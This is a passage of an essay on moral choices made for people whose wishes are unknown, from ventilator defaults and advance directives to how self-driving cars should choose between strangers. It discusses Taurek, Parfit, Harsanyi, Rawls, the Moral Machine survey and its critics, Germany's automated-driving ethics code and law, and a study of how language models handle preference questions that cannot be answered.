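In the example, the harm of wrongly using the ventilator is only 1, partly because the doctors can stop later. If the daughter is an hour away and has her mother's wishes in writing, that harm falls further, to perhaps 0.2. The doctors should then start the ventilator unless the chance that the woman would want it is below about 4%. A reversible option can be the best choice even when the person is very unlikely to want it, because it leaves time to find out.

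Earp and colleagues point out that if doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, nobody can ever ask her whether that was right. A patient who is treated and recovers can complain if she didn't want the treatment. A system that learned from complaints would therefore receive feedback about unwanted treatment but never about treatment it had wrongly withheld, and might gradually come to withhold too much.

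Software often has easier ways to keep a choice open. An assistant asked to clean up a desktop can move the files into a folder instead of deleting them, and tell the user where they are. An assistant arranging dinner can wait if the meal isn't until tomorrow. Waiting is sensible when the user's answer is likely to arrive in time and little will go wrong before then.

Some choices are reversible in theory but rarely reversed. Sunstein says he once accepted three free months of several magazines and was still paying for them many years later, although he didn't like them. Relatives may find it harder to agree to stop a ventilator than to refuse one at the start. A system that picks an option because someone can undo it should also make sure that somebody revisits the decision. The American rule for emergency treatment does this by requiring doctors to seek consent to continue.

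Sometimes there is no reversible option and no time to ask. A patient who is bleeding to death may belong to a religion that forbids transfusions. If she does, a transfusion would irreversibly violate her faith, and if she doesn't, withholding it would kill her needlessly. The doctors can still compare the expected losses. That comparison doesn't help with the two pedestrians, because there is little doubt about what each of them wants, but their wishes conflict.

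### Do language models notice when they should ask?

An assistant that asks only when necessary has to recognise when it doesn't know enough. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested whether four language models could do this. They gave the models a person's preferences and asked questions about them, some of which couldn't be answered from those preferences.

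In one task, the models received a person's ranking of 50 items and had to determine which of two bundles of items the person would prefer. A guest who has ranked ten dishes, for example, would presumably prefer her first and fifth choices to her second and sixth, since each dish in the first pair ranks above its counterpart. But whether she would prefer her first and tenth choices to her fourth and fifth depends on how much she likes each dish, which the ranking doesn't show, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. The table gives the results for complete rankings, incomplete rankings and rankings with ties.

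| Model | Right when the ranking settles the answer | Said it couldn't tell when the ranking doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 0–20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0–10% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 7–17% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85–100% | 0% |

When the models should have said they couldn't tell, they nearly always picked the bundle containing the highest-ranked single item, even when the choice was between one item and more than twenty others. They also rarely said they were making an assumption, so a user would have had no reason to suspect a guess.

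In another task, closer to the case of the silent guest, the models had to rank four items, two of which were missing from the person's list. They should have ranked only the two listed items, but GPT-5.2, Claude and GPT-OSS never did this, and Gemini did it at most 20% of the time. Gaps were easier to spot when a question concerned a single missing item. GPT-5.2 always recognised that it couldn't answer such questions, while Gemini did so at most half the time.

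Giving the models "not enough information" as an answer option helped in some cases and hurt in others. In a task that presented preferences as a long series of pairwise comparisons, Claude almost never recognised unanswerable questions unprompted, but it recognised nearly all of them when the multiple-choice answers included that option. However, it also chose the option for questions it could have worked out, and its accuracy on one set of these fell from 100% to 33%. Gemini's stayed at 100%. An assistant with Claude's problem might keep asking the guests about things they had already told it.

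Letting the models write and run code didn't solve the problem either. It removed their mistakes on very long lists, but they still got the bundle questions with no answer wrong every time, because they wrote their assumption into the program. Telling them not to make assumptions didn't reliably work.

Hosseini and colleagues also tested the models on problems where everyone's preferences were known but no outcome could meet the required standard of fairness or stability. When the models could report that no solution existed, they identified more of the unsolvable problems but also wrongly called more of the solvable ones unsolvable.

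These results probably exaggerate how badly an assistant would handle a dinner order, because the lists were long and formal, and an allergy is a much more familiar thing to ask about than the tenth item in a ranking. All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. The experiments also measured whether a model admitted that it couldn't answer, not whether it could ask the person a useful question. To ask one, an assistant needs some sense of which answers would change its choice. If it doesn't know whether a guest is allergic to nuts or whether she prefers still or sparkling water, only the allergy is worth interrupting her to ask about.

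### Asking before the emergency

Someone could have asked the stroke patient about her wishes last year, while she could still answer. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) argues that enthusiasm for AI that predicts patients' wishes shouldn't distract from helping people record those wishes themselves. Between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital can't make their own decisions when important ones come up, and a study the paper cites found that only about one in three American adults had completed any kind of advance directive.

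They give two reasons for preferring a recorded wish to a prediction. The wish is better evidence because it comes directly from the person. It is also a decision. Someone who writes an advance directive is using her authority over her own care, and nobody can use that authority for her by predicting what she would want.

Many people never write an advance directive because the forms are long and the subject is unpleasant. Others write something too vague to use, or put it where no doctor will find it. Funer and Hempeler describe digital tools for each of these problems. The DiAD app simulates future states of health and helps people record what they would want in each. The website PREPARE for Your Care helps people think through their values and talk to their families. Electronic health records can prompt a doctor to raise the subject and make the finished document available in an emergency.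 A review of web-based programmes found that users liked them and recorded their wishes more often. But a review of American apps found them limited in quality and scope, and many earlier efforts to promote advance care planning had little uptake.

Earp and colleagues report a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that an AI trained on a person's own data could draft her advance directive while she is still well, so that she can correct or approve it. This would turn an inferred preference into a stated one and catch many errors while she can still fix them. A similar but more limited proposal for resuscitation decisions would tell people what share of patients like them would want resuscitation at a given chance of survival.

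A completed draft is also a default. People may approve it because they are tired, or because they assume the software's answers are better than their own, and the result will look like a considered decision. Funer and Hempeler warn that AI tools may steer people towards particular answers, oversimplify hard trade-offs or invent medical facts. A more cautious design could leave the most important questions blank, or give the arguments for each option before showing a prediction. That would take longer, and some people would give up before the end.

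Even very good tools will miss many people. Funer and Hempeler accept this and think prediction could still be useful for patients who leave no guidance. Talking about death remains taboo for many families, and a healthy twenty-year-old has little reason to think about ventilators. People who do fill in a form can't foresee every illness. Only institutions that hold a copy of an advance directive can follow it, so it can't help the dinner guests or the two people in the road.

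## Why should strangers be treated equally, and what does equal treatment mean?

Both pedestrians want the car to miss them, so knowing their preferences wouldn't tell the software which way to swerve. Most people would probably say that it should treat them equally, since they are strangers and neither has an obviously better claim. But "equal treatment" can mean several things:

- equal chance, where each person has the same probability of being helped;
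- equal weight, where each person's interests count the same, so that larger numbers outweigh smaller ones;
- feature-blindness, where the choice ignores personal features such as age, sex or status.

If the pedestrians looked alike, a coin toss would satisfy all of these. But one looks about twenty and may have sixty years left, while the other looks about eighty and has perhaps ten. A system that gave the same weight to a year of anyone's life would spare the younger one, while a feature-blind system would ignore their ages.

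*Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) has a simple example of impartiality. One outcome gives Tom, Dick and Harriet 1, 2 and 3 units of well-being, and another gives them 3, 1 and 2. It seems natural to call the outcomes equally good, because they differ only in who gets which amount. This reasoning doesn't help us compare outcomes when the amounts themselves differ, as they do between one death and five.

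### One person against five

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, discusses a case that he takes from the philosopher Philippa Foot. Someone has a small supply of a drug, and six people will die without it. Five of them need a fifth of the supply each. The sixth, whom Taurek calls David, needs all of it. The owner of the drug could decide in any of these ways:

| Rule | David's chance | Chance for each of the five | Average number saved |
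|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin between David and the five | 50% | 50% | 3 |
| Hold a lottery weighted by group size | 17% | 83% | 4.3 |
| Always save the larger group | 0% | 100% | 5 |

The average for the lottery is

1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 5 ≈ 4.3.

All three rules are feature-blind, because none of them depends on who the six people are. Only the coin toss gives everyone an equal chance of being saved. Always saving the five follows from giving each life equal weight, since five lives then count for more than one. The lottery is a compromise that draws one of the six names at random and saves everyone on that person's side. Each name is equally likely to be drawn, but each of the five is also saved if another of the five is drawn.

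The coin toss loses more lives on average as the larger group grows. With fifty people against one, it saves 25.5 people on average, while the weighted lottery saves about 49. When there is only one person on the other side, the lottery's average is always within one life of the best possible result, so it leaves David some hope at a fairly small loss. Ben Saunders defended weighted lotteries in a 2009 paper. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, also rejects the idea that we must choose between counting the numbers and valuing equal chances.

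### Should the numbers count?

Taurek would toss a coin to decide whether to save one person or fifty others. As Sanders explains the view, it would make no difference if there were ten billion others.

Taurek's main reason is that he doesn't accept that five deaths are simply worse than one. He asks whom they are worse for. David's death is worse for David, and each of the five would lose only their own life. Taurek says that many people's minor headaches don't add up to anyone having a migraine. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, he would save five of them rather than one, because he would add up their value to him. But he cares about people because of what each of them stands to lose, and he doesn't think those losses can be added together.

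Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replies that we already add up suffering within a single life. Someone can sensibly decide that fifty minor headaches would be worse than one migraine, although they would never feel all fifty at once. If the headaches belong to fifty people, the comparison is rougher, but "more suffering" still means the same thing. This seems right, but it doesn't follow that we should always prevent the larger total. Parfit leaves room for the view that we should spare one person a terrible harm rather than any number of people a trivial one. That view wouldn't favour saving David over the five, since each of them faces a harm as bad as his.

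Taurek also argues from the common view that David could take the drug himself and let the five die if it were his. He infers that anyone else who owned the drug could take David's side too, unless they had a special obligation to the others. Parfit answers that David may take the drug because he is the one who would die. Someone may perhaps keep their own arm rather than save a stranger's life, but a bystander who would lose nothing should save one stranger's life rather than another stranger's arm. Taurek doesn't think the bystander has to, but it is hard to see why anyone would accept that unless they were already convinced that the numbers don't count.

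Taurek argues that tossing a coin shows equal concern for each person, and that none of the six could complain of being wronged. Parfit thinks that equal concern leads to the opposite conclusion: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." He sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin between two strangers, where nothing is lost by it. With five on one side, he accepts that there is some reason to give David a chance, but thinks that the five lives outweigh it.

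Even Taurek accepts that a Coast Guard captain evacuating a volcanic island may have a duty to sail to the larger group first. The ship isn't the captain's own, and the islanders all have an equal claim to it. If they had to agree on a policy before knowing where they would be during an eruption, they could all choose to save the larger number, because this would give each of them the best chance of rescue. In the drug case too, someone equally likely to be any of the six would have a 50% chance of surviving under the coin toss, 72% under the lottery and 83% if the rule was to save the five.

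People no longer all agree to this when they know which group they will be in. If few people lived in the south of the island, the southerners would be paying for a ship that always went north. David would have a similar complaint if he had a lifelong condition that required five times the usual dose.

A car on a public road is more like the captain's ship than a private supply of medicine. Most pedestrians are sometimes alone and sometimes in a group, so a rule that favours larger groups would improve nearly everyone's chances. Hospital software that favours larger groups is harder to defend to patients with rare illnesses, who will always be in the smaller group.

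### Choosing without knowing who you are

The economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to defend equal weight, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Heath (1988) describes its two conditions. The person choosing has an equal chance of ending up in anyone's place, and must judge each place by the feelings and attitudes of whoever occupies it. If there are *n* people, and *U* stands for how good an option is for each of them, a rational chooser would pick the option with the highest value of

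(*U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₙ) / *n*.

This is the average level of well-being, which gives everyone's well-being the same weight. If the six people who need the drug have equally good lives ahead of them, saving the five is better by this measure.

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, also imagines people choosing behind what he calls a veil of ignorance, but they are choosing the basic principles of their society. They don't know their class, their talents, or even what they value in life. They can still choose principles that protect their access to primary goods, which are things it makes sense to want whatever else one wants, such as liberties, opportunities and money. These goods would help them pursue whatever aims they turn out to have.

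An automated system choosing for someone who hasn't stated a preference is in much the same position. It could look for a default useful to people with very different aims. Being alive is necessary for almost any aim, which is a reason to put the stroke patient on the ventilator. Rawls allows that some people may turn out not to want more of the primary goods and says they don't have to accept more, but the patient can't decline the ventilator while she is unconscious.

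Harsanyi and Rawls disagree most about probability. In Rawls's version, people have no evidence that they are equally likely to be anyone, so he thinks they should ignore such odds, especially as they will have to justify the decision to their descendants. He expects them to choose equal basic rights and to allow economic inequalities only when these benefit everyone, particularly the worst-off.

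Harsanyi argues in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that judging each option by its worst possible outcome leads to absurd decisions. Someone in New York who followed this rule would have to turn down an excellent job in Chicago because the plane might crash. He also describes two patients with pneumonia when there is only enough antibiotic to treat one. One is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would gain a few months of life. Harsanyi says that Rawls's principle would give the drug to the cancer patient because he is worse off, while common sense would give it to the healthy one.

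The example is a good objection to using the principle in a hospital. It is a weaker objection to Rawls, who was writing about the structure of society. Parfit notes that Rawls would not apply the principle to individuals.

Putting the worst-off first gives different answers in the drug case depending on whether we compare results or chances. If we compare results, the options tie, because at least one person dies whatever happens. Harsanyi describes a version of the principle that breaks such ties by looking at the second worst-off person. This version favours the five, because that person lives if the five get the drug and dies if David gets it. If we compare chances, the principle favours a coin toss, because any other odds would leave somebody with less than a 50% chance of living.

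### When nothing distinguishes two strangers

Suppose the car's cameras can make out two people in fog, but only as human shapes. A simple argument for treating them equally is that favouring one requires a reason, which would have to be some difference between them, and the software hasn't found any. Taurek reasons similarly about strangers for whom he has no special concern.

This shows that the software has no reason to prefer either pedestrian, but not that it should toss a coin. A car that always swerved left wouldn't favour anyone because of who they were. Any objection to always swerving left therefore has to rest on something other than favouritism. For example, if the pavement were usually on the left, people on foot would bear more of the risk than people in other cars.

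An assistant that knows nothing about an individual can still have relevant information about people in general. The principle of insufficient reason, which Rawls discusses, is to treat all possibilities as equally probable when there is no evidence about them. But an assistant that knew nothing about a dinner guest would be foolish to conclude that she had a 50% chance of being allergic to nuts, because it knows roughly how common such allergies are.

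When the fog lifts, the cameras show that one pedestrian is old and the other young, so a lack of information is no longer a reason to treat them equally. The same is true if the system has data showing that one patient needs a drug more urgently than another, or that one of the people in the road is the owner's daughter. Anyone who still wants equal treatment has to argue that the system should ignore this information.

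Rawls's veil of ignorance is an argument for equal treatment. He asks people to choose principles of justice as if they didn't know whether they were rich or talented, so that nobody can tailor the principles to their own advantage. He answers the objection that it is irrational to throw away information by arguing that an agreement between people who knew their positions would reflect their bargaining power.

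But equal treatment doesn't require a system to ignore every difference between people. A patient's sex should make no difference to whether an ambulance comes, though it may matter to the treatment she gets. Ignoring a feature has to be justified separately for each feature and each decision. One general reason to ignore features is that a system may misread them or have learned prejudices about them, as a language model can from its training text.

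### The same menu for everyone

Giving people identical things can treat them unequally. If a host serves eight guests identical steaks, a vegetarian can eat only the potatoes. In Taurek's starker example, five people each need a fifth of a drug supply to survive, and David needs all of it. If the owner gave each of the six a sixth, everyone would die.

So identical treatment favours people whose needs and tastes happen to match what is on offer. The person who chose the menu may not notice this because, as Rawls observes, we often keep our own character and preferences when we imagine being someone else. A host who loves steak can imagine being a guest and sincerely conclude that the guests will be delighted. Harsanyi's second condition rules this out by requiring the host to judge the meal by each guest's own tastes.

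If the assistant is to give the guests equal weight, it has a reason to find out what they want, since equal concern may require serving eight different meals.

A uniform default may not work out fairly over time, because the same people can lose on each occasion. The economist Francis Edgeworth thought that doing the most good on each occasion would probably be best for each person in the long run. Rawls answers that this works only if the decisions are small and fairly independent, and if people's positions change at random or something else spreads the gains evenly. Diners' diets don't change at random from one dinner to the next, so if 90% of people like the standard dish, the other 10% may go hungry every time.

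A uniform default at least avoids guesses based on a guest's surname or appearance, and some uniform defaults are fairer than others. Mushroom risotto is fairer than steak because more guests can eat it. But choosing it requires thinking about the minority, and a guest who can't eat mushrooms will still need something else.

Tailoring can also create inequalities. If the assistant knows one guest's tastes well and nothing about the other six, it may order his favourite dish and make a safe guess for everyone else. It would show more equal concern by asking the other six what they like.

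### Reasons to favour one stranger over another

Greater need is probably the most widely accepted reason to depart from equal chances. Few people would toss a coin to decide between saving one stranger's life and another's arm. Saving the life is compatible with giving both strangers equal weight, because one would lose more than the other. But "greater need" can mean either being worse off or standing to benefit more. In Harsanyi's example, the cancer patient is worse off, but the otherwise healthy patient would gain more from the antibiotic. Harsanyi uses "greater need" to mean a greater benefit, and someone who gives priority to the worst-off would disagree. A hospital that tells its software to prioritise need therefore has to specify which meaning it intends.

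Age is more controversial. One argument for sparing the younger pedestrian is that she has more years to lose, and another is that she has lived fewer. Parfit says that when we ask who would be worst off, we should think about whole lives, so that people who suffered yesterday have a stronger claim to relief today. He was writing about pain, but the same reasoning suggests that someone who dies at twenty is worse off than someone who dies at eighty.

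These arguments can conflict. A twenty-year-old with a year to live has lived fewer years than a healthy sixty-year-old, but would also lose fewer by dying.

A critic could reply, in the spirit of Taurek, that the older pedestrian would lose everything she has left, which may matter as much to her as sixty years would to someone else. Old people would also learn from an age rule that public machines will protect them less. Defenders of the rule can say that it permanently disadvantages nobody, because everyone who lives long enough is on each side of it in turn. That is a better defence than any for a rule about sex or race, but it doesn't work for people who were already old when the rule came in, and age is easy to misjudge from a camera image. Many people in surveys about self-driving cars prefer to spare the young, but that preference needs a defence of this kind before it can justify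 a rule.

Some people would also favour whoever isn't to blame for the danger. If one pedestrian crossed on a green signal and the other ran out against a red one, it may seem unfair for the careful one to die. Parfit allows for this view when he describes suffering as an evil "if undeserved". But nobody deserves to die for crossing carelessly, and the software can't determine whether the person was reckless, confused or running after a child. Responsibility may still be a reasonable tie-breaker when the facts are clear and the harms are equal. Killing two careless people to save one careful one would be much harder to justify.

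Finally, how far someone may favour the people they love depends partly on their role and on whose resources they are using. Taurek thinks that he could give the drug to David if David were a friend, and Parfit says that we ought to give priority to our own children. But in Taurek's example of the captain, rescuing friends first would be a breach of duty, because the ship belongs to everyone.

### May an AI put its user first?

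It isn't clear that exchanging messages with someone for ten years gives an assistant the kind of tie that justifies partiality. Taurek would save David rather than five others because he knows and likes David, and so cares more about him. Parfit thinks that mere preference is too weak to excuse letting five people die, but that it may make a difference if we would be losing someone we love. Nobody has shown that an AI system loses anything in this way when a user dies. A long record of someone's messages gives an assistant information about that person, which it could have without caring about them at all.

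An assistant could have obligations to its user without any feelings, though. Taurek mentions contracts and suggests that a doctor may have special obligations to regular patients. A user who pays for an assistant can expect it to work on their dinner rather than a stranger's. The assistant is also spending the user's money, much as Taurek's rescuer is using his own drug. If the host may choose a restaurant close to home, the assistant may book it, even if it is slightly less convenient for the guests.

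An assistant may favor its user only as far as the user may favor themselves. People may give some priority to themselves, but as Parfit says, they should save a stranger's life before their own umbrella. If it would be wrong for the host to serve satay to a guest with a nut allergy because the host likes it, it is equally wrong for the assistant to do so on the host's behalf, since delegating a choice to software doesn't give anyone a new right to neglect other people.

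Putting the user first also becomes a problem at scale. Asking a friend to queue for concert tickets does little harm to others, but if millions of people have assistants that book every ticket within seconds, people without one may never get a seat. The same assistant may also work for both sides of a conflict, and in that case "put the user first" doesn't determine what it should do.

We could ask what people would agree to if they didn't know whether they would be the user or the stranger. They would probably accept assistants that favour their users in small matters, since most people would expect to benefit at some point. They would be much less likely to accept this for a hospital bed or a place in an ambulance. Strangers have an equal claim to these, and a system that distributes them is in the captain's position, whatever its contract with the user says.

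A carmaker might likewise promise buyers that its software will always protect the people inside the car. The passengers could point to a contract, and they might never buy a car that might sacrifice them. But the pedestrians didn't agree to that contract, and they have as much right to use the road as the passengers.

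## What do people and the law want from self-driving cars that must choose between strangers?

Before a self-driving car goes on sale, someone has to decide what it will do about the two pedestrians. In 2016, a team based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched the Moral Machine, a website where anyone could say how such cars should act. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. They argue that carmakers and governments need to know public opinion, because people who find the rules unacceptable may refuse to buy self-driving cars or to share the roads with them. They don't think public opinion should automatically become policy.

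### How the Moral Machine worked

Visitors saw pictures of a car whose brakes had failed. The car would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each group had one to five members, drawn from twenty characters that included babies, doctors, homeless people, criminals, dogs and cats.

The scenarios varied in nine ways. Six concerned the characters: their species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The other three concerned the situation: whether the car had to swerve, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. In a session of 13 scenarios, one was entirely random and two focused on each of the six character features. The situation varied at random in all 13. There were about 26 million possible combinations, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

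Because several things changed at once, a single click didn't show why the visitor had made it. The team used conjoint analysis, a statistical method that separates the effects of features that vary together. For age, it estimates

P(a character is spared, if young) − P(a character is spared, if old),

averaged over everything else in the scenarios. The answer was 0.49. When the young are on one side and the old on the other, exactly one side survives, so a gap of 0.49 means that people spared the young about 75% of the time and the old about 25%.

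People most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They had a moderate preference for sparing pedestrians who were crossing legally. They also tended to spare people of higher status, fitter people and women, and had weak preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for keeping the car on course. Among individual characters, people most favored sparing babies, girls, boys and pregnant women, and they ranked criminals slightly below dogs.

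Preferences differed between countries. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in one that included France and most of Latin America. People from more economically unequal countries favoured high-status characters more strongly. Among the 492,921 visitors who gave details about themselves, though, men and women leaned the same way on every feature, and so did religious and less religious people.

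The visitors were volunteers who had found a popular website, so they weren't a representative sample of their countries. They also knew exactly who everyone in each scenario was and who would die, information a real car usually wouldn't have.

### What a forced choice hides

A bigger problem is that nobody could answer that the car should ignore age. The Moral Machine was a forced choice, a test question that offers no option to treat the parties equally or to decline. (Some tests of language models have the same problem.)

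Suppose that 49% of people would always spare the young. The other 51% think age should make no difference, so they decide on other grounds and spare the young half the time. The young then survive in

0.49 + 0.51 × 0.5 = 0.745

of the scenarios, and the gap between young and old is 0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49. That is exactly what the Moral Machine found, even though most people in the example want a car that ignores age. The same result could also come from a population in which everyone moderately favours the young. The average can't tell us which population we are looking at.

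Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested what happens when people can also choose to treat lives equally. Their main study had 1,174 participants in the United States and 1,178 in Britain, in samples that roughly matched each country's population. It covered eight of the nine features, one at a time, leaving out species. About half of the participants, chosen at random, had to say, for example, whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The rest could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally.

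When people had to choose whom to save, their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's, although the sample was different and the questions were simpler. For example, 87.7% would save women over men, but 97.9% chose to treat the sexes equally when they had that option.

So it seems that hardly anyone wants a car to consider sex, but most people lean slightly towards saving women if they have to pick. A forced choice shows which way people lean but not how strongly, so a faint preference shared by nearly everyone can look like a strong one. This distortion is worse when a question mentions only one feature, because people who think that feature shouldn't matter have no other basis for choosing. Moral Machine visitors could instead decide by the number of people or by who was crossing legally.

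Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about numbers, where people wanted to save more lives. Bigman and Gray also consider a survey that forced people to choose between killing Black people and white people. The totals might well reveal racial bias, but they wouldn't show that people wanted racist cars on the road.

Some participants may have picked "treat their lives equally" because it sounds much nicer than "kill elderly people". Bigman and Gray therefore reworded the option for 843 Americans to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature being tested. Large majorities still chose it for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). The clear exception was obeying the law, where 53.1% wanted the car to spare law-abiding people over law-breakers, perhaps because they blamed the law-breakers for the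 danger.

993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One considered only the structure of the situation, such as how many people were at risk and whether the car would have to swerve. The other also considered personal features such as age, sex and status. Most (89.9%) chose the car that ignored personal features. The forced choice limits what this result shows, because someone who wanted a car to consider age, but not sex or status, could not choose one.

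### The reply from the Moral Machine's creators

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, published alongside the criticism, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) accept that the way researchers ask about these preferences can affect the answers, and that their visitors couldn't say outright that they wanted equality. But they point out that anyone who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it when choosing, and that if millions had done so, age would have ended up at the bottom of the ranking. That is true if nearly everyone had ignored age, but the 51% example shows that a bare majority wouldn't have been enough.

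Their objection about wording is stronger. In the main study, the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the one for equal treatment. They say it would have been just as accurate to offer a car that will "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Even the milder rewording seems to have made a difference, since support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions. Some of that drop may be due to the reworded study's different pool of participants.

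They also had unpublished data of their own. After their 13 decisions, visitors could choose to see a page with nine sliders, one for each feature. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and putting it in the middle meant treating the two equally. The middle had no label that could make it sound attractive or unattractive. The results covered 585,531 people:

- For species, number, age and lawfulness, the most common answer was not equality. People favoured humans, larger groups, the young and those crossing legally.
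- For sex, fitness and social status, the most common answer was equality. The same was true of passengers against pedestrians and of swerving against staying on course.

Social status was the only feature on which people's slider answers clearly differed from the original results. People had favoured high-status characters when choosing between pictures, but they most often put the slider in the middle. Awad and colleagues suggest that the pictures had brought out a bias that people wouldn't want a car to act on.

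The sliders had a flaw. Each one started at an estimate of the person's preference, based on the choices they had just made, rather than in the middle. People tend to stay near a default, so those who had spared the young in the pictures may have left the slider close to where they found it. The team found the same pattern when it looked only at people who had moved the slider in question. That doesn't fully solve the problem, since someone can move a slider and still stop too near its starting point. But people did move the status slider back to the middle, which suggests that the starting position didn't fully determine their answers.

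### Ignoring age doesn't tell the car where to go

Bigman later helped test a more precise version of the equal option. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) point out in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that feature-blindness, which they call impartiality, rules out some ways of deciding but leaves several open. If a car is heading for a woman and can avoid her only by swerving into a man, an impartial car can't decide by sex, but it could toss a coin, alternate from one accident to the next, always swerve right, or always stay on course.

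Some of these rules work badly alone. Suppose a car is about to hit a mother and her child. It can swerve left and kill only the child, or swerve right and kill only the mother. A car that always stays on course would kill both. Tossing a coin to choose between the two swerves would save one of them without favouring either.

Paulo and colleagues asked 102 people nine questions each about choosing between a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, or a man and a woman. Each question also offered one specific rule that ignored these differences, rather than a vague option to treat people equally. Participants chose the rule 76% of the time when it was to stay on course, 67% when it was to choose at random, and 61% when it was to alternate. The researchers think staying on course appeals to people because it doesn't involve a deliberate decision to kill someone.

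The options, including the feature-blind one, also stated who would die, so the support for equality is hard to attribute to gentle wording, at least for sex and status. For age, however, 59% wanted to save the child.

The table compares the three attempts to let people express a preference for equality.

| Feature | Chose to ignore it (Bigman and Gray, reworded option) | Chose a feature-blind rule (Paulo and colleagues) | Most common slider position (Awad and colleagues) |
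|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 92.6% | 89.5% | Equal |
| Fitness | 88.8% | Not tested | Equal |
| Social status | 84.7% | 73.5% | Equal |
| Age | 61.1% | 41.2% | Favour the young |
| Lawfulness | Under 47% | Not tested | Favour the law-abiding |

Both sides of the debate can agree that people, when they have a way to say so, want cars to save more lives and not to choose by sex, fitness or status. The main dispute is about age. Support for treating children and the elderly equally was 77% with Bigman and Gray's original wording, 61% with the harsher wording and 41% when the alternative was a specific rule. The last figure is the least precise because it comes from only 102 participants, but a fall that large is unlikely to be just chance.

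Many people may have no settled view about age. Awad and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and it fits the evidence that people often construct preferences when asked for them. If so, further surveys might keep producing different answers, none of them the true one.

It is also unclear how far the support for equality extends beyond the West. Bigman and Gray surveyed only Americans and Britons, and acknowledge that other cultures may differ. The Moral Machine reached far more countries, but its main results came from forced choices. A weak preference for the young in Japan, for instance, could mean that many people there want cars to ignore age, or that some want to spare the young and others the old.

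### The German ethics code

Germany wrote its rules before the Moral Machine's results came out. In 2016, the transport minister appointed a group of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and others, under a former constitutional judge, to draw up ethical guidelines. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) produced twenty. Most of them concern safety, liability and data, and one requires designers to prevent dilemmas from arising in the first place. Guideline 9 covers accidents that the car can't avoid. It has four parts:

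- Cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution.
- Nobody may offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- Those who help to create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't.

The ban on using personal features has no exceptions. Awad and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that the ban clashes with the strong public preference for sparing children. They warned that a government adopting such a rule will have to explain it and should expect a backlash when a car kills a child.

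The guideline is less clear about numbers. It forbids offsetting victims but allows programming that reduces injuries, which seems odd because such programming may kill one person to save five. The commission's explanation is that the program is chosen before anyone knows whom it will kill. If it lowers every road user's risk by the same amount, adopting it is in everyone's interests at that point, including those of its future victims. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which protects everyone in advance although it will harm a few. The islanders who agree that the rescue ship should sail to the larger group reason in much the same way.

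But the commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. The commission was following a 2006 ruling by Germany's constitutional court against a law that would have let the military shoot down hijacked planes. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because doing so treats them as mere instruments.

So if a car is heading for five people in the road, it may not swerve onto the pavement and kill a bystander. If it is skidding towards six people and can steer to miss either one or five of them, everyone is already in danger, and the commission thought it reasonable to choose the course that kills the fewest people. But its members couldn't fully agree on this, and they recommended further study.

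The guideline also limits what a carmaker can promise its customers. The commission doesn't think passengers have a duty to die for others, but a car that saved its passengers by swerving into a bystander would break the rule against sacrificing people who aren't involved.

Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist on the commission, discussed the choice between a child and an older person in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview headlined "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". Programmers can't completely avoid deciding this, since staying on course is also a rule they would have chosen, but they can avoid basing the decision on who the people are.

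### From guideline to law

The code was only advice, but Germany put part of it into law in 2021, when it added rules for cars without a driver to its road traffic act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). The rules apply to cars that operate in approved areas. Each car must have an accident-avoidance system that

1. aims to prevent and reduce harm;
2. gives the highest priority to human life when it must damage one thing or another;
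3. gives no further weight to personal characteristics when it can't avoid endangering one human life or another.

This means the software may not use the fact that one pedestrian looks about eighty and the other about twenty. The ban covers only unavoidable danger to life, so the software may still use age in ordinary driving, for example by slowing down near children because they might run into the road. That distinction matters because cars divide risk between people far more often than they have to choose whom to kill.

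Unlike the code, the act gives no examples of personal characteristics in this clause. Age and sex obviously count, but crossing on a red light is arguably an action rather than a characteristic. It is therefore unclear whether the act would allow a car to take it into account, as many people in the surveys wanted.

The clause also doesn't mention the number of victims. It neither repeats the code's ban on offsetting victims nor requires the car to save the larger group. A carmaker could argue that a system designed to reduce harm should kill one person rather than five, and that being part of a larger group isn't a personal characteristic. A court might reply that the 2006 ruling still forbids sacrificing that one person.

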